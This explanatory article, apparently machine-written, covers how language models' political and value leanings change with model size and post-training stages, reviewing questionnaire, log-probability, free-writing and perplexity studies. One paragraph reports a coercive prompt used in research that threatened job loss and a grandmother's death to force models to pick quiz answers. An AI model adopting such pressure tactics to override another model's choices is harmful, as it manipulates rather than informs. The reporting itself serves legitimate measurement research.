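# How dispositions on value-laden questions change with model scale and post-training

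## What are these dispositions, and which steps of training could shape them?

Large language models produce text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Developers first train a model on a very large body of text, then turn it into an assistant that follows instructions through further stages of training. When people ask these assistants contested questions, the answers tend to follow patterns. For example, a model may lean left on tax policy or turn down gambles that most people would take. Researchers want to know whether such patterns change in a regular way as models grow and go through more training, because a regular trend would allow forecasts about models that nobody has built yet.

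*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) uses the example question "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" A model fresh from the first stage of training is hard to question because it continues text instead of answering. It might produce a second survey question, an angry forum post about borders, or a dull paragraph on both sides, and it might produce something else on a second try. A model that has also been trained on example requests and answers would probably reply in an assistant's voice, with whatever stance was common in the examples. Further training on which of two answers people prefer might make the reply warmer and better organised, and might also change its stance. In the paper's illustration, the first model is neutral on immigration and the finished one supports it.

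A disposition is a model's tendency to answer or act in one direction on questions where people's values differ. The term does not imply that the model believes anything. Researchers measure dispositions over many prompts because a model picks its words partly at random, which makes one answer weak evidence. Bhatia and colleagues drew five answers from every model to each of 550 questions on 11 topics, and had another model, GPT-4o, sort the answers into support, neutral and oppose. They used the average share of answers in each category as their measurement.

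### Direction, decisiveness and consistency

Suppose a small model answers 100 questions about immigration and supports it in 30 answers, opposes it in 10 and stays neutral in 60. A larger model supports it in 60, opposes it in 20 and stays neutral in 20. Both models support immigration three times as often as they oppose it, so their direction, meaning which side they favor, is the same. But decisiveness, meaning how often a model takes any side, doubles from 40% to 80%. Researchers who counted only supportive answers would find a rise from 30% to 60% and could easily describe it as a move to the left.

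Bhatia and colleagues found both kinds of change when they trained one small base model, Llama 3 3B, on two public sets of example answers. WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot, mainly made the model less decisive, raising the share of neutral answers on immigration by 38 percentage points. Alpaca, a set of machine-written examples, shifted the direction of the model's answers. Support rose by 15 points while the neutral share hardly moved, so opposition must have fallen by about as much.

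Consistency is how stable the choice is when the wording changes. Two models can each support immigration in half their answers, even if one answers each question the same way under every wording and the other changes its answer to every question with the wording. *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (Moore, Deshpande and Yang, 2024) measured consistency across paraphrases, across related questions on one topic, between multiple-choice and open-ended versions, and across four languages. On 8,000 questions, models were fairly consistent overall. Base models, which had only learned to predict text, were more consistent than fine-tuned ones, whose consistency also varied more by topic. This does not fit the natural guess that further training gives a model firmer positions.

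So "dispositions change with scale" can be true in one of these senses and false in the other two.

### The stages of training

Pretraining comes first and uses most of the data. Software cuts text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and adjusts the network so that each actual next token becomes more probable. The result, called a base model, can continue text in many voices because millions of people wrote its training data. Its leaning on a question is how much probability it gives to each kind of continuation. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) compares a base model, Llama 3.1 405B, with Tülu 3 405B, a chat model made from it. Given the opening words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the base model supplied George W. Bush and then went on to gambling law and the rights of plant breeders. The chat model named Bush, gave his dates in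 office and stopped.

Everything after pretraining counts as post-training. Instruction tuning, or supervised fine-tuning (SFT), keeps the same prediction task but trains on example requests paired with good answers. Lambert describes its main purpose as teaching format. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (Fan, 2026) describes mathematically how SFT pulls the model's distribution of answers towards that of whoever wrote the examples. As a side effect, if those writers leaned one way on immigration, or avoided the subject, the model learns that along with the format.

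Preference training uses comparisons. Raters see two answers to one request and choose the better. In the older method these choices train a reward model, a second network that gives each answer a score. The usual assumption, called the Bradley–Terry model, ties scores to choices through the gap between them: with equal scores raters split evenly, and with a gap of one point they choose the higher-scoring answer about 73% of the time. Several algorithms can then use the comparisons:

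- Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) has the language model write answers, scores them with the reward model, and adjusts the network in small steps so that high-scoring answers become more likely. It subtracts a penalty when the model drifts from its starting point. It also needs a "critic", an extra network that estimates what score to expect.
- Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, drops the critic. The model writes a group of answers to the same prompt, and each answer's score counts relative to the group's average. The version in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) keeps a penalty for drift.
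- Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does without a separate reward model. It works straight from the pairs, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, with the starting model as the yardstick.

Many recent models also go through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program checks the answer, for instance to a mathematics problem. Human raters' opinions on topics such as immigration don't directly affect the reward in this step.

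*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models whose developers released the training data and intermediate versions. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens. It was followed by a "midtraining" stage of 100 billion tokens, a stage for long documents, and then SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. For the 32-billion-parameter model, building the base took about 47 days and post-training about nine. The midtraining data deliberately included instructions and worked reasoning, so the "base model" had already been trained on some assistant-style text before post-training began. Comparing it with the finished chat model would miss any effect that text had already had.

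The order of post-training stages also varies between model families. According to *Represented but misread* (2026), OLMo 2 went through SFT, DPO and then reinforcement learning, whereas Apertus 1.5 had reinforcement learning before DPO and a separate alignment stage at the end. A claim that "the second stage" of post-training changes some leaning in one family may therefore not apply to another.

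### What "scale" measures

Scale usually means parameter count, the number of adjustable values in the network. An 8B model has eight billion parameters. Some studies instead use the amount of training data or training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used in training. A common estimate of compute is six operations per parameter per training token. Other studies rank models by capability, measured by their score on a standard test.

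Across released models, compute, network size, the amount of training text and test scores tend to rise together. A developer with a larger budget buys more compute and uses it to train a bigger network on more text, because a big network with too little text is a poor use of the money. This raises test scores. Bigger models are also often newer, with newer data filters and post-training. A chart on which larger models lean further in some direction therefore can't show, on its own, that size was responsible.

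Parameter count, training compute and capability scores do not always rise together. In results that Ettinger and colleagues report on MATH, a set of competition problems, Olmo 3.1 Think 32B scores 96.2, while the older OLMo 2 32B scores 49.2 with the same number of parameters. Apertus 70B has more than twice as many parameters and scores 36.2. Qwen 3 32B scores 95.4, close to the newer Olmo model, after training on roughly six times as many tokens, which by the rule of thumb means about six times the compute. Part of the gap between the two Olmo models reflects post-training for step-by-step reasoning. Capability scores therefore partly measure post-training, and a study that plots dispositions against them mixes the effects of scale and post-training. Comparing several sizes within one model family separates these effects better, provided the developer used the same recipe for all of them.

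### Starting point and push

In its standard idealised form, preference training aims to maximise the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model. The penalty is a number β (beta) times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new probabilities have moved from the reference model's. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes β as setting how heavily this movement is penalised.

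The problem has an exact solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, took from earlier work and built DPO on:

new probability of an answer ∝ starting probability × exp(reward / β)

The exponential comes from a balancing condition. At the optimum, no transfer of probability from one answer to another can improve the total. For that to hold, the reward minus β times the logarithm of (new probability / starting probability) has to be the same for every answer, and rearranging gives the formula. For two answers the constant of proportionality cancels:

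new odds = starting odds × exp(reward difference / β)

Say the starting model supports immigration over opposing it by 60 to 40, odds of 1.5, and the reward for the supportive answer is higher by exactly β. The multiplier is exp(1), about 2.72. The new odds are about 4.08, or roughly 80 to 20. Other starting points respond differently to the same push:

| Starting share for the favoured answer | Reward difference equal to β | Reward difference of 2β |
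|---|---|---|
| 60% | 80% | 92% |
| 50% | 73% | 88% |
| 20% | 40% | 65% |
| 1% | 3% | 7% |

If preference training moves an evenly split model to giving one answer 73% of the time, the same push leaves a model that started at 20% still mostly giving the other answer. Two models can therefore go through identical preference training and end up favoring opposite answers. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read the formula as an update on evidence, with the starting model as the prior belief and the reward as the evidence. They also explain that the penalty is there because, without it, the best strategy is to put all probability on the single highest-scoring answer. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, put the same worry in political terms. If 51% of raters prefer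 one answer and the reward model captures this perfectly, a model trained with no penalty gives that answer every time. A penalty prevents this but lets the reference model's own bias through.

Rafailov and colleagues use the instruction-tuned model as the reference, or "starting point", so the 60:40 odds in the example would normally already include the effects of SFT. The odds between two individual answers can be far more lopsided than that. When Xiao and colleagues sampled pairs of answers from Llama-2-7B, the reference model's relative probability for one of the two was mostly close to 0 or 1, perhaps because answers of different lengths have very different probabilities. The overall odds of a stance can still be moderate, because a stance covers a huge number of possible answers.

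The formula matches some results from actual training. Bhatia and colleagues found that the preferred and rejected answers in two popular preference datasets differ mostly in style and seldom in stance. The reward difference between stances should then be near zero and the multiplier near one, so the leaning should stay about where SFT left it. This is broadly what they observed. With PPO, a larger β also held the model closer to its starting point, as the formula predicts. With DPO, however, they report larger shifts under a larger β, which the formula does not explain.

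Fan notes that PPO and GRPO only approximate the idealised objective, and a run of finite length need not reach the optimum. Some developers also replace the reference model with the latest version of the model partway through training. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows that, in theory, k rounds of this have the same effect as dividing β by k. Two rounds of the push in the example would take 60% to 80% and then to 92%, even though the penalty appears just as strict in each round.

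The reward may itself depend on pretraining, because developers usually build a reward model out of a language model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) found that reward models keep some of the leanings of the language models they are built on. Among one-word answers to the question of what is the greatest thing ever, a reward model built on Google's Gemma scored variants of "Love" highest, while one built on Meta's Llama scored "Freedom" highest, although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data. If a company makes its reward model from its own base model, pretraining can enter the formula twice, through the starting odds and through the reward.

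The formula also treats each prompt separately, as if the model could change its answer on immigration without changing any others. But real networks use the same parameters for every prompt, so training on cooking advice and polite refusals can shift answers about immigration even when no rater saw a question about it.

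## How can a base model's leaning be compared with a chatbot's?

To check whether training on recipes and refusals can shift a model's answers about immigration, one can ask it the same questions before and after that training. The chatbot will answer them, but the base model may just continue the text. Researchers have tried several ways around this problem, but each has flaws.

### Quizzes and voting questionnaires

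The Political Compass Test is an online quiz of 62 propositions, such as "the freer the market, the freer the people". The respondent picks one of four options from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option, and the site converts the answers into two coordinates, one from economic left to right and the other from libertarian to authoritarian. Voting-advice questionnaires are similar, but they ask about current policies and compare the respondent with parties or politicians.

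Even chatbots often fail to complete the quiz. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) gave ten chat models each proposition and its four options, without requiring them to choose one. Zephyr, a small open model, and three of the four GPT models never gave a valid answer. A Mistral model had the highest rate of valid answers, at 75.8%. In a sample of invalid answers, 95% emphasized that the model could not express an opinion, and 63% included arguments for both sides.

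Röttger and colleagues reviewed twelve earlier studies, ten of which had used prompts meant to make the model pick an option. They tried several such prompts themselves, the most extreme of which warned that the user would lose their job and their grandmother would die if the model didn't pick one. GPT-4 still gave almost no valid answers. One Mistral model complied every time, with or without that warning.

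Forced answers also depend heavily on wording. When the researchers asked GPT-3.5 to "state" its opinion instead of asking how it "perceives" a proposition, its coordinates moved from (−1.5, −1.9) to (−3.2, −4.4), a larger distance than the quiz put between Joe Biden and Donald Trump in 2020. Across ten near-identical wordings, GPT-3.5 gave contradictory answers to 23 of the 62 propositions. It stayed in the libertarian-left quadrant throughout, but a comparison of two model sizes using one prompt each could show a shift this large even if the leaning hadn't changed.

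*Only a Little to the Left* (2025) is a rare study that gives such questionnaires to base models as well. It places the base models near zero and their instruction-tuned versions further left. However, the base models' answers were of poor quality and their estimates very uncertain, and a model that picks options at random also averages out near the centre, so the result does not establish that instruction tuning moved neutral models. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) states that in its own test, which shuffles the answer formats, a model that answers without regard to content scores near zero, so a small score mainly indicates a weak signal.

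A model's measured leaning can also depend on which voting questions it is asked. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, gave 66 models the 75 policy questions of Smartvote, a Swiss voting-advice service, and compared their answers with those of 184 members of the Swiss National Council. The models looked left-leaning on these questions, but on real Swiss referenda they came closest to the centrist parties. Two models voted no on 83–94% of the referenda, at similar rates for progressive and conservative proposals. On a questionnaire made up mostly of progressive proposals, those two would have scored as conservative.

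### Reading an answer from the probabilities

Researchers can measure a base model's answer from its token probabilities instead of having it write a response. They present the question with its options labelled A, B and so on, end the prompt with "Answer:", and record the probability the model gives to each letter as the next token. They then ignore all other tokens and rescale the letters' probabilities to total 100%. If A gets 6% and B gets 4%, the result is 60% to 40%, even though 90% of the probability went to tokens that were not answers. The method, which usually uses the logarithms of the probabilities, works on any model for which these values are available. However, it produces a precise-looking figure whether or not the model has processed the question in any useful way.

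The same method works for forced-choice pairs, where the model has to pick between two outcomes, such as a tax cut and a new hospital. The main danger is that the order of the options biases the answer. Suppose a model answers "A" 80% of the time regardless of content. With the tax cut listed first, it seems to prefer tax cuts by four to one. When the researcher swaps the order and averages the two results, the preference is exactly 50%, because the model was responding only to position.

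*Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) put 25 questions from a US census survey to 43 models, ranging from 110 million to 175 billion parameters. All the models had a substantial bias towards the option labelled "A", and it was strongest in the small ones. With the options in their usual order, base models spread their answers steadily more evenly as size increased. This trend disappeared after averaging over different answer orders, when base models of every size gave each option nearly the same probability. Instruction-tuned models varied more from question to question, though not consistently in the direction of the human answers.

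A language model has no sex or health insurance, so it is perhaps unsurprising that its answers to census questions are spread evenly across the options. A related pattern appeared in opinion surveys, where models looked most similar to whichever social groups had the most evenly spread answers. The similarity therefore depends more on how those groups answered than on any leaning in the models.

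Order effects also do not necessarily shrink as models grow. *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (2023) reports an order effect of 24.9 for Llama 2 7B and 45.8 for the 13B version, on the study's own scale. Replacing "allow" with "forbid" moved the 7B model's answers more than changing the order did.

*Polyglots or Multitudes?* (Labat, Ollion and Yvon, 2026) is the fullest test on value questions. The researchers took 24 questions from the European Values Study, a survey that human translators had already put into eight languages. Each question has five possible answers, including a neutral one. They made 5,760 versions of each question by combining all 120 orders of the answers, all eight languages, two kinds of option symbol and three ways of ending the prompt (nothing, a space or a new line). They then counted how often each model gave its most frequent answer, which would be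 20% of the time if it picked at random.

Only seven of 32 models scored above 40% on the ten questions used for screening, and all seven were instruction-tuned. The clearest matched pair is the two versions of Llama 3.1 70B. The chat version scored 62.7% on those questions, while the base version scored 27.6%, not far above chance. Larger models also tended to score higher, though not consistently. Across all 24 questions, the chat versions of Qwen 2.5 rose from 43.7% at 7B to 58.8% at 72B. But when the researchers merged "agree" with "strongly agree" and "disagree" with "strongly disagree", the 7B model beat the 32B one.

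Consistency also depended on the question. In every language, all seven models mostly rejected the statement that men have more right to a job than women when jobs are scarce. Their answers to statements about work and family duties varied by language.

Yvon and another colleague later summarised the result as showing that surveys cannot assess base models, because the answers vary too much with the phrasing of the prompt. "Phrasing" is a little imprecise, because Labat and colleagues changed the layout and the language but did not paraphrase the questions, a gap they acknowledge. Paraphrasing is unlikely to make a base model's answers reliable, though, if they change with the order of the options. The finding looks solid for this way of extracting answers, but it does not cover others.

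Labat and colleagues' result seems to clash with that of Moore and colleagues, who found base models more consistent than fine-tuned ones. The choice of measure could explain part of the difference. A model that gives each of five options a probability of about 20% will look very stable if researchers compare whole distributions, but very unstable if they count only the top answer, as Labat and colleagues did.

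### Letting the model write

Open-ended prompts are closer to how people use chatbots. Röttger and colleagues asked two chat models, GPT-3.5 and Mistral, to write blog posts, opinion pieces and similar texts on the same 62 propositions, and used GPT-4 to label each text as agreeing, disagreeing or neither. They checked 200 of the labels by hand and found 99% correct for one model and 100% for the other. GPT-3.5 switched from mostly agreeing in the multiple-choice format to mostly disagreeing in free writing on 19 propositions, and Mistral did so on 23. Neither model switched the other way on any proposition. The multiple-choice results therefore probably reflected, in part, a tendency to agree with whatever proposition was presented.

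A request for a blog post is still an instruction, and a base model may not follow it. It is better suited to completing unfinished sentences. *The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026) compared the internal states of the base and chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B, and also gave both models 84 openings to complete. The base model continued "Abortion access in America should be" with "a right, not a privilege", and "Medicare for All would" with "be a disaster for the American people". The chat model gave a neutral overview in both cases.

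The base model's stance evidently depends on who would typically write the opening it is given. Given "The Heritage Foundation promotes", it continued in the voice of that conservative think tank. The average stance over 84 openings therefore depends partly on which openings the researcher chose. A classifier that is nearly perfect on a chatbot's clear opinion pieces may also do worse on base-model text when it rambles.

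Base models can also continue news articles. *Quantifying Generative Media Bias* (2024) compares generated articles with real ones and finds a significant political shift only in the instruction-tuned models. This agrees with the questionnaire results, and it is more persuasive than another questionnaire would be because it doesn't depend on a base model picking an option.

### Perplexity

Lerner and Yvon (2026), in *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties*, dropped the questions altogether. They measured how well models predict what politicians have already said. For a text of L tokens to which the model gives probability P,

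perplexity = 2^(−(1/L) × log₂ P)

If a model gives every token that actually comes next a probability of 1/25, its perplexity is 25. A lower perplexity means the model gave the actual text a higher probability. Models split text into tokens differently, so perplexities are not generally comparable between model families. The researchers therefore also calculated bits per character.

The study compared five base models with their chatbot versions: Gemma 3 4B, Qwen3 4B and 8B, and Llama 3.1 8B and 70B. The texts, in 37 languages, came from party programmes and from debates in national parliaments and the European Parliament. For the programmes and national debates, the parties' texts were matched on length, because longer texts are easier to predict per character. The European Parliament texts came from a dataset built for *Assessing the Political Fairness of Multilingual LLMs* (Lerner and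 Yvon, 2025) to study translation, with every sentence available in 21 languages.

In most languages, how well a model predicted a text varied significantly with the party behind it. For the programmes, the researchers ranked five party families in each of ten languages, with four points for the best-predicted family and none for the worst. Equal treatment would average two points. Social democrats averaged 3.0 to 3.3 across the ten models, and nationalist and radical-right parties 0.4 to 0.8. A selection of the European Parliament results, in perplexity, shows how little the order changes with either size or training:

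| Group | Llama 3.1 8B, base | 8B, chat | 70B, base | 70B, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Socialists and Democrats (centre-left) | 25.2 | 30.0 | 17.7 | 20.4 |
| European People's Party (centre-right) | 25.1 | 29.8 | 17.8 | 20.4 |
| Europe of Freedom and Democracy (Eurosceptic right) | 25.4 | 30.1 | 17.9 | 20.5 |
| United Left/Nordic Green Left | 27.7 | 32.8 | 19.7 | 22.7 |
| Greens/European Free Alliance | 30.1 | 36.0 | 21.0 | 24.4 |
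| Members without a group | 30.8 | 36.9 | 21.7 | 25.2 |

Across the eight groups in the study, the base and chat versions' perplexities correlate at 0.99 for Llama and Qwen and 0.97 for Gemma. Lerner and Yvon conclude that a model's political fairness comes from pretraining and that instruction tuning hardly affects it. The chat version also tended to produce worse translations for groups whose translated sentences were less predictable to the base model.

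However, this result is weaker evidence about leanings than it seems. Perplexity measures how familiar a text is to a model, and a model can predict a statement well without tending to express that view itself. Both models in a pair are also scored on the same texts, so anything that makes one group's sentences hard to predict, such as rare names or unusual topics, raises both scores and strengthens the correlation. Finally, the chat models are scored on these sentences without a user request, while post-training mostly shapes how a model responds to requests.

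The pattern is hard to read as a political leaning, because the centre-left and centre-right are level, the Eurosceptic right is just behind them and the Greens are near the bottom. The study does show that instruction tuning barely changes how predictable party language is, using a measure that works equally well on base and instruction-tuned models. But a chatbot's answers on tax or abortion could still have changed a lot.

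### A default or a view?

Even with better prompts, forced choice faces a more basic objection, because it makes a chatbot that would normally set out both sides commit to one. Tam gives the example of asking a model to agree or disagree that the government should regulate corporations more. The model's choice may reflect a real tilt towards liberal policies, or only a default that happens to match the liberal answer on such items, and the quiz result would be the same. Röttger and colleagues argue similarly that the side a model picks only under pressure is poor grounds for a conclusion about the model.

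A default is still behaviour. Röttger and colleagues note that developers train chatbots towards particular default positions, which researchers can in principle measure. Some uses also require a choice. A model that ranks job applicants has to put someone first, so the forced choice is no reason to dismiss the results. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) cites a finding that instruction-tuned models favour female and Black applicants and disadvantage applicants with disabilities, with much weaker effects in base models.

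The reply is right, but it only justifies measuring the default in the task where the model must choose, and defaults don't seem to carry over well from one task to another. Barmettler's models leaned left on a questionnaire but were centrist on referenda. A questionnaire score is therefore evidence about how a model responds in similar situations, and using it to predict anything else requires a further study.

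### What the Political Compass measures

A quiz score can be stable and still be mislabeled. In *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) gave 26 chat models three quizzes, ten times each: the Political Compass, 8 Values and SapplyValues, which scores attitudes to authority separately from cultural progressivism. They entered the models' answers on the official websites to get the same scores a person would.

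The Compass's social axis barely correlated with the authority score on SapplyValues (0.054), although it should have tracked that score if it measured authoritarianism. Its correlation with cultural progressivism was −0.643, meaning that models with more progressive cultural answers tended to score as less authoritarian. Sakhawat and colleagues conclude that the axis conflates social conservatism with authoritarianism when researchers apply it to model outputs. Propositions such as "sex outside marriage is usually immoral" may contribute to this, since a person can agree without wanting the law to forbid it.

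Nearly all the models sat in the libertarian-left quadrant, and correlations within such a narrow group tend to be weak, so the correlation of 0.054 may understate the true link. However, the correlation of −0.643 came from the same group. If larger models drift towards "libertarian" on the Compass, it is safer to say that their answers become more culturally progressive.

The economic axes of the two quizzes agreed more closely, at 0.550. That gives some support to *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025), which defends the Compass as a consistent basis for large comparisons and cites evidence that models lean the same way across different tests.

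The audit also found that differences between models explained about 90% or more of the variation in scores. The researchers kept the prompt fixed, so this shows only that models answer consistently when asked the same thing in the same way, and it doesn't resolve the complaints about unstable answers. They tested no base models. In a separate task, the models labelled the political slant of news articles, and a model's economic score was not significantly related to its errors on economic news.

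### What a sound comparison needs

A study that wants to attribute a difference in leaning to scale or to a training stage needs at least the following:

- Matched pairs for training stage, and several sizes from one family with one recipe for scale.
- Many paraphrases and answer orders, with the spread reported. A gap between two models means little if it is smaller than the gap between two wordings for the same model. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) relays the argument that a model whose answers change with the wording may lack a grasp of the concepts and have no stable bias to measure.
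- Reversed items, so that half the propositions point each way and a model that always agrees, or always votes no, ends up in the middle.
- A count of invalid answers for each model. If the base model answers 30% of the questions and the chatbot 95%, their averages cover different questions. For log-probabilities, the equivalent is the share of probability that fell on the listed options at all.
- More than one instrument, including one that doesn't rely on following instructions, such as sentence openings or perplexity.

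## Do larger models lean further left?

On political questionnaires, the larger chat models in a family usually score further left than the smaller ones. But a model's score can move left while it still favours the same side, for instance because it stops answering "neutral". Nearly all the evidence also comes from post-trained models, so little is known about the effect of size alone.

### A German voting questionnaire

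Exler, Schutera and colleagues (2025), in *Large Means Left*, gave seven open chat models the Wahl-O-Mat, a voting-advice questionnaire that a German federal agency publishes before each major election. The 2025 version has 38 statements, for example that all motorways should have a speed limit, or that Germany should use nuclear power again. The models had to answer yes, neutral or no to both the German original and an English translation.

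The Wahl-O-Mat gives each user an alignment score with every party. Counting yes as 0, neutral as 1 and no as 2, the formula is

alignment = average over all statements of (1 − ½ × |party's answer − model's answer|)

An identical answer therefore earns 1 point and an opposite answer earns 0. A neutral answer earns half a point when the party said yes or no.

To get a single left–right number, the researchers imagined a parliament in which five parties win seats in proportion to their alignment with the model. They spaced the parties evenly in the order in which they sit in the Bundestag: Die Linke (left) at −1, the Social Democrats at −0.5, the Greens at 0, the Christian Democrats at +0.5 and the far-right AfD at +1. The model's score is the average position of all the seats. Answering in English, Llama 3 70B had alignments of 79%, 70%, 70%, 38% and 25% with the five parties, so its score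 is

(−79 − 35 + 0 + 19 + 25) / 282 ≈ −0.25

or 25% left of centre. The zero for the Greens is odd, because the paper itself describes them as centre-left, and it probably makes some models look more centrist than they are.

On average, the models with 7 or 8 billion parameters scored 9% left of centre, those with 32 billion scored 14%, and the two largest scored 22%. Applying the formula to the alignments in the paper's appendix gives a score for each model:

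| Model | Parameters | Left of centre, German | Left of centre, English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 7B | 5% | 2% |
| Llama 2 7B | 7B | 8% | 14% |
| Llama 3 8B | 8B | 13% | 13% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 32B | 15% | 11% |
| Simplescaling s1 | 32B | 13% | 17% |
| Llama 2 70B | 70B | 17% | 22% |
| Llama 3 70B | 70B | 23% | 25% |

Release date and language mattered less than size. The Llama 3 models scored about 3 percentage points further left than Llama 2 models of similar size, which Exler and colleagues treat as an effect of release date. The average score was 13.5% in German and 15.0% in English, but individual models shifted in both directions between the two languages, by 3.5 points on average.

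The increase from small to medium models is weak evidence because it compares different families, and both 32B models are reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. Mistral also lowers the small group's average. The other two small models average about 12%, close to the medium group's 14%. The comparison within each Llama family is more convincing. Averaged over the two languages, the score rises with model size from 11% to 19% in Llama 2 and from 13% to 24% in Llama 3. However, these are only two pairs of models, all post-trained, answering 38 statements with one wording per language.

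The study extends *Assessing Political Bias in Large Language Models* (Rettenberger, Reischl and Schutera, 2024), in which three of the same researchers gave five of these models the Wahl-O-Mat questionnaire for the 2024 European election. Llama 3 70B again stood out. In German, it aligned 88% with the Greens and 21% with the AfD, while the 8B version aligned 30% with the AfD. In English, Llama 2 7B answered "neutral" so consistently that its alignment could not be calculated.

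Most models were more neutral in English in the 2024 study and in German in the 2025 study. The 2025 study used different statements, but it also used a different prompt. The 2024 prompt placed the words "My opinion in one word:" after the marker that ends the user's turn, so that the model would continue as if it had already started its answer. The 2025 prompt asked for the answer inside special tags. How often a model answers "neutral" therefore seems to depend partly on the prompt, which is a problem because neutral answers can change the score.

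### The same trend in 14 languages

In *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025) gave the Political Compass Test, which has no neutral option, to seven chat models from three families: Llama 3.1 at 8B and 70B, Qwen 3 at 8B, 14B and 32B, and Aya Expanse at 8B and 32B. Each model answered in 14 languages, and the question before each proposition was worded in 11 ways.

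In all three families, larger models scored further towards the libertarian left than smaller ones. The shift was especially clear in Aya Expanse. The 8B model's results were scattered over several quadrants depending on the language, while nearly all of the 32B model's results clustered in the libertarian left. The pattern was weaker in Turkish, Slovenian, Polish and Persian. In Turkish, for instance, the 8B Aya model was firmly in the authoritarian right, and the 32B model only came closer to the centre.

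Some models still gave unusable answers, but these don't explain the trend. All three families moved left with size, even though the larger Llama 3.1 model gave fewer unusable answers in almost every language, the larger Aya Expanse model usually gave more, and the Qwen models gave practically none at any size.

Option order is a more serious concern, because Gurgurov and colleagues always listed the answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". According to *Navigating the digital spectrum*, a model that always picks the first option in this order gets an economic score of about zero and a social score of +4.36, well into the authoritarian half. A small model with even a moderate habit of picking the first option would look less libertarian than it should. Gurgurov and colleagues checked that no model simply repeated one answer and found only slightly more disagreement than agreement,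 which rules out an extreme habit but not a mild one.

### Fewer neutral answers, or a different side?

In the earlier immigration example, the larger model took sides more often without changing direction. The Wahl-O-Mat formula scores such a change as a larger lean. Suppose a left and a right party take opposite sides on every statement. A small model answers "neutral" half the time and sides with the left party in 60% of its other answers. Each neutral answer is worth half a point with each party, so the neutral answers add 0.25 to both alignment scores. The other answers add 0.30 to the left party's score and 0.20 to the right party's, for totals of 0.55 and 0.45.

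A larger model keeps the 60:40 split but never answers "neutral", so its scores are 0.60 and 0.40. The gap between the two parties has doubled from 0.10 to 0.20, even though the models take the left side equally often when they take a side. In general,

measured lean = share of decided answers × (left share − right share of decided answers)

With one party at −1 and the other at +1, the seat-based score would rise from 10% to 20%, close to the rise from 9% to 22% in the real study.

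Neutral answers probably explain Mistral's low English score, since the model answered "neutral" to 35 of the 38 statements. But they can't explain why Llama 3's English score rose from 13% for the 8B model to 25% for the 70B model, because neither model gave any neutral answers in English.

However, a model can also take a side without responding to the statement. Suppose the small model never answers "neutral", but picks yes or no at random on half the statements and sides with the left 60:40 on the other half. Overall it sides with the left 55% of the time, so its alignment scores are again 0.55 and 0.45. A larger model with the same leaning and no random answers would get 0.60 and 0.40. Paraphrasing and reversing the statements would reveal this difference, but counting neutral answers would not. Exler and colleagues used one wording per language, so the Llama 3 result could come from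 a stronger leaning or from fewer random answers.

*Navigating the digital spectrum* is the closest test. It covers four sizes each of instruction-tuned Gemma 3 and Qwen 3, with 300 combinations of language, wording, option order and other prompt features. The researchers took the most probable answer to each proposition and checked whether it was left-leaning on the economic axis or libertarian on the social axis. A model that ignored the propositions would score 0.50.

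| Family and axis | Smallest model | Second | Third | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (1B, 4B, 12B, 27B), economic | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.71 |
| Gemma 3, social | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| Qwen 3 (4B, 8B, 14B, 32B), economic | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Qwen 3, social | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.69 |

The share rises with size in every row. The smallest Gemma model chose one of the "strongly" options on about 79% of the economic propositions, more than any other model in the study, but its share is at chance because those answers didn't lean consistently in either direction.

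The larger models also followed political roles more closely, including right-wing ones. When the researchers told the Gemma models to answer as a right-wing libertarian, the share of their economic answers that leaned right rose from 0.50 in the 1B model to 0.85 in the 27B model. A model whose answers depend more on the propositions will express any leaning more clearly, whether that leaning is its default or assigned by the prompt. So I expect that part of the leftward trend comes from larger models answering less randomly, though we can't tell from these figures how much.

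Ceron, Falk and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Prompt Brittleness*, tried to remove random answers before measuring political leaning. They collected 239 statements from voting-advice questionnaires in seven European countries and wrote three paraphrases, a negated version and an opposite version of each. Six chat models with up to about 70 billion parameters had to support or oppose each version. The researchers also varied the instructions and the order of the two answers, and sampled 30 responses to each prompt. A statement counted towards a model's leaning only if the model kept the same position throughout.

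Larger models passed these tests on more statements, and their answers still agreed more with left-leaning parties. This is the best evidence that the trend is more than neutral or random answers. It isn't conclusive, because each model passed on its own set of statements, so the comparison between sizes is partly between answers to different questions. The models' answers favoured environmental protection, a larger welfare state and a liberal society, but also law and order, which the study counts as right-wing. They showed no consistent preference on migration and foreign policy.

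### Reward models

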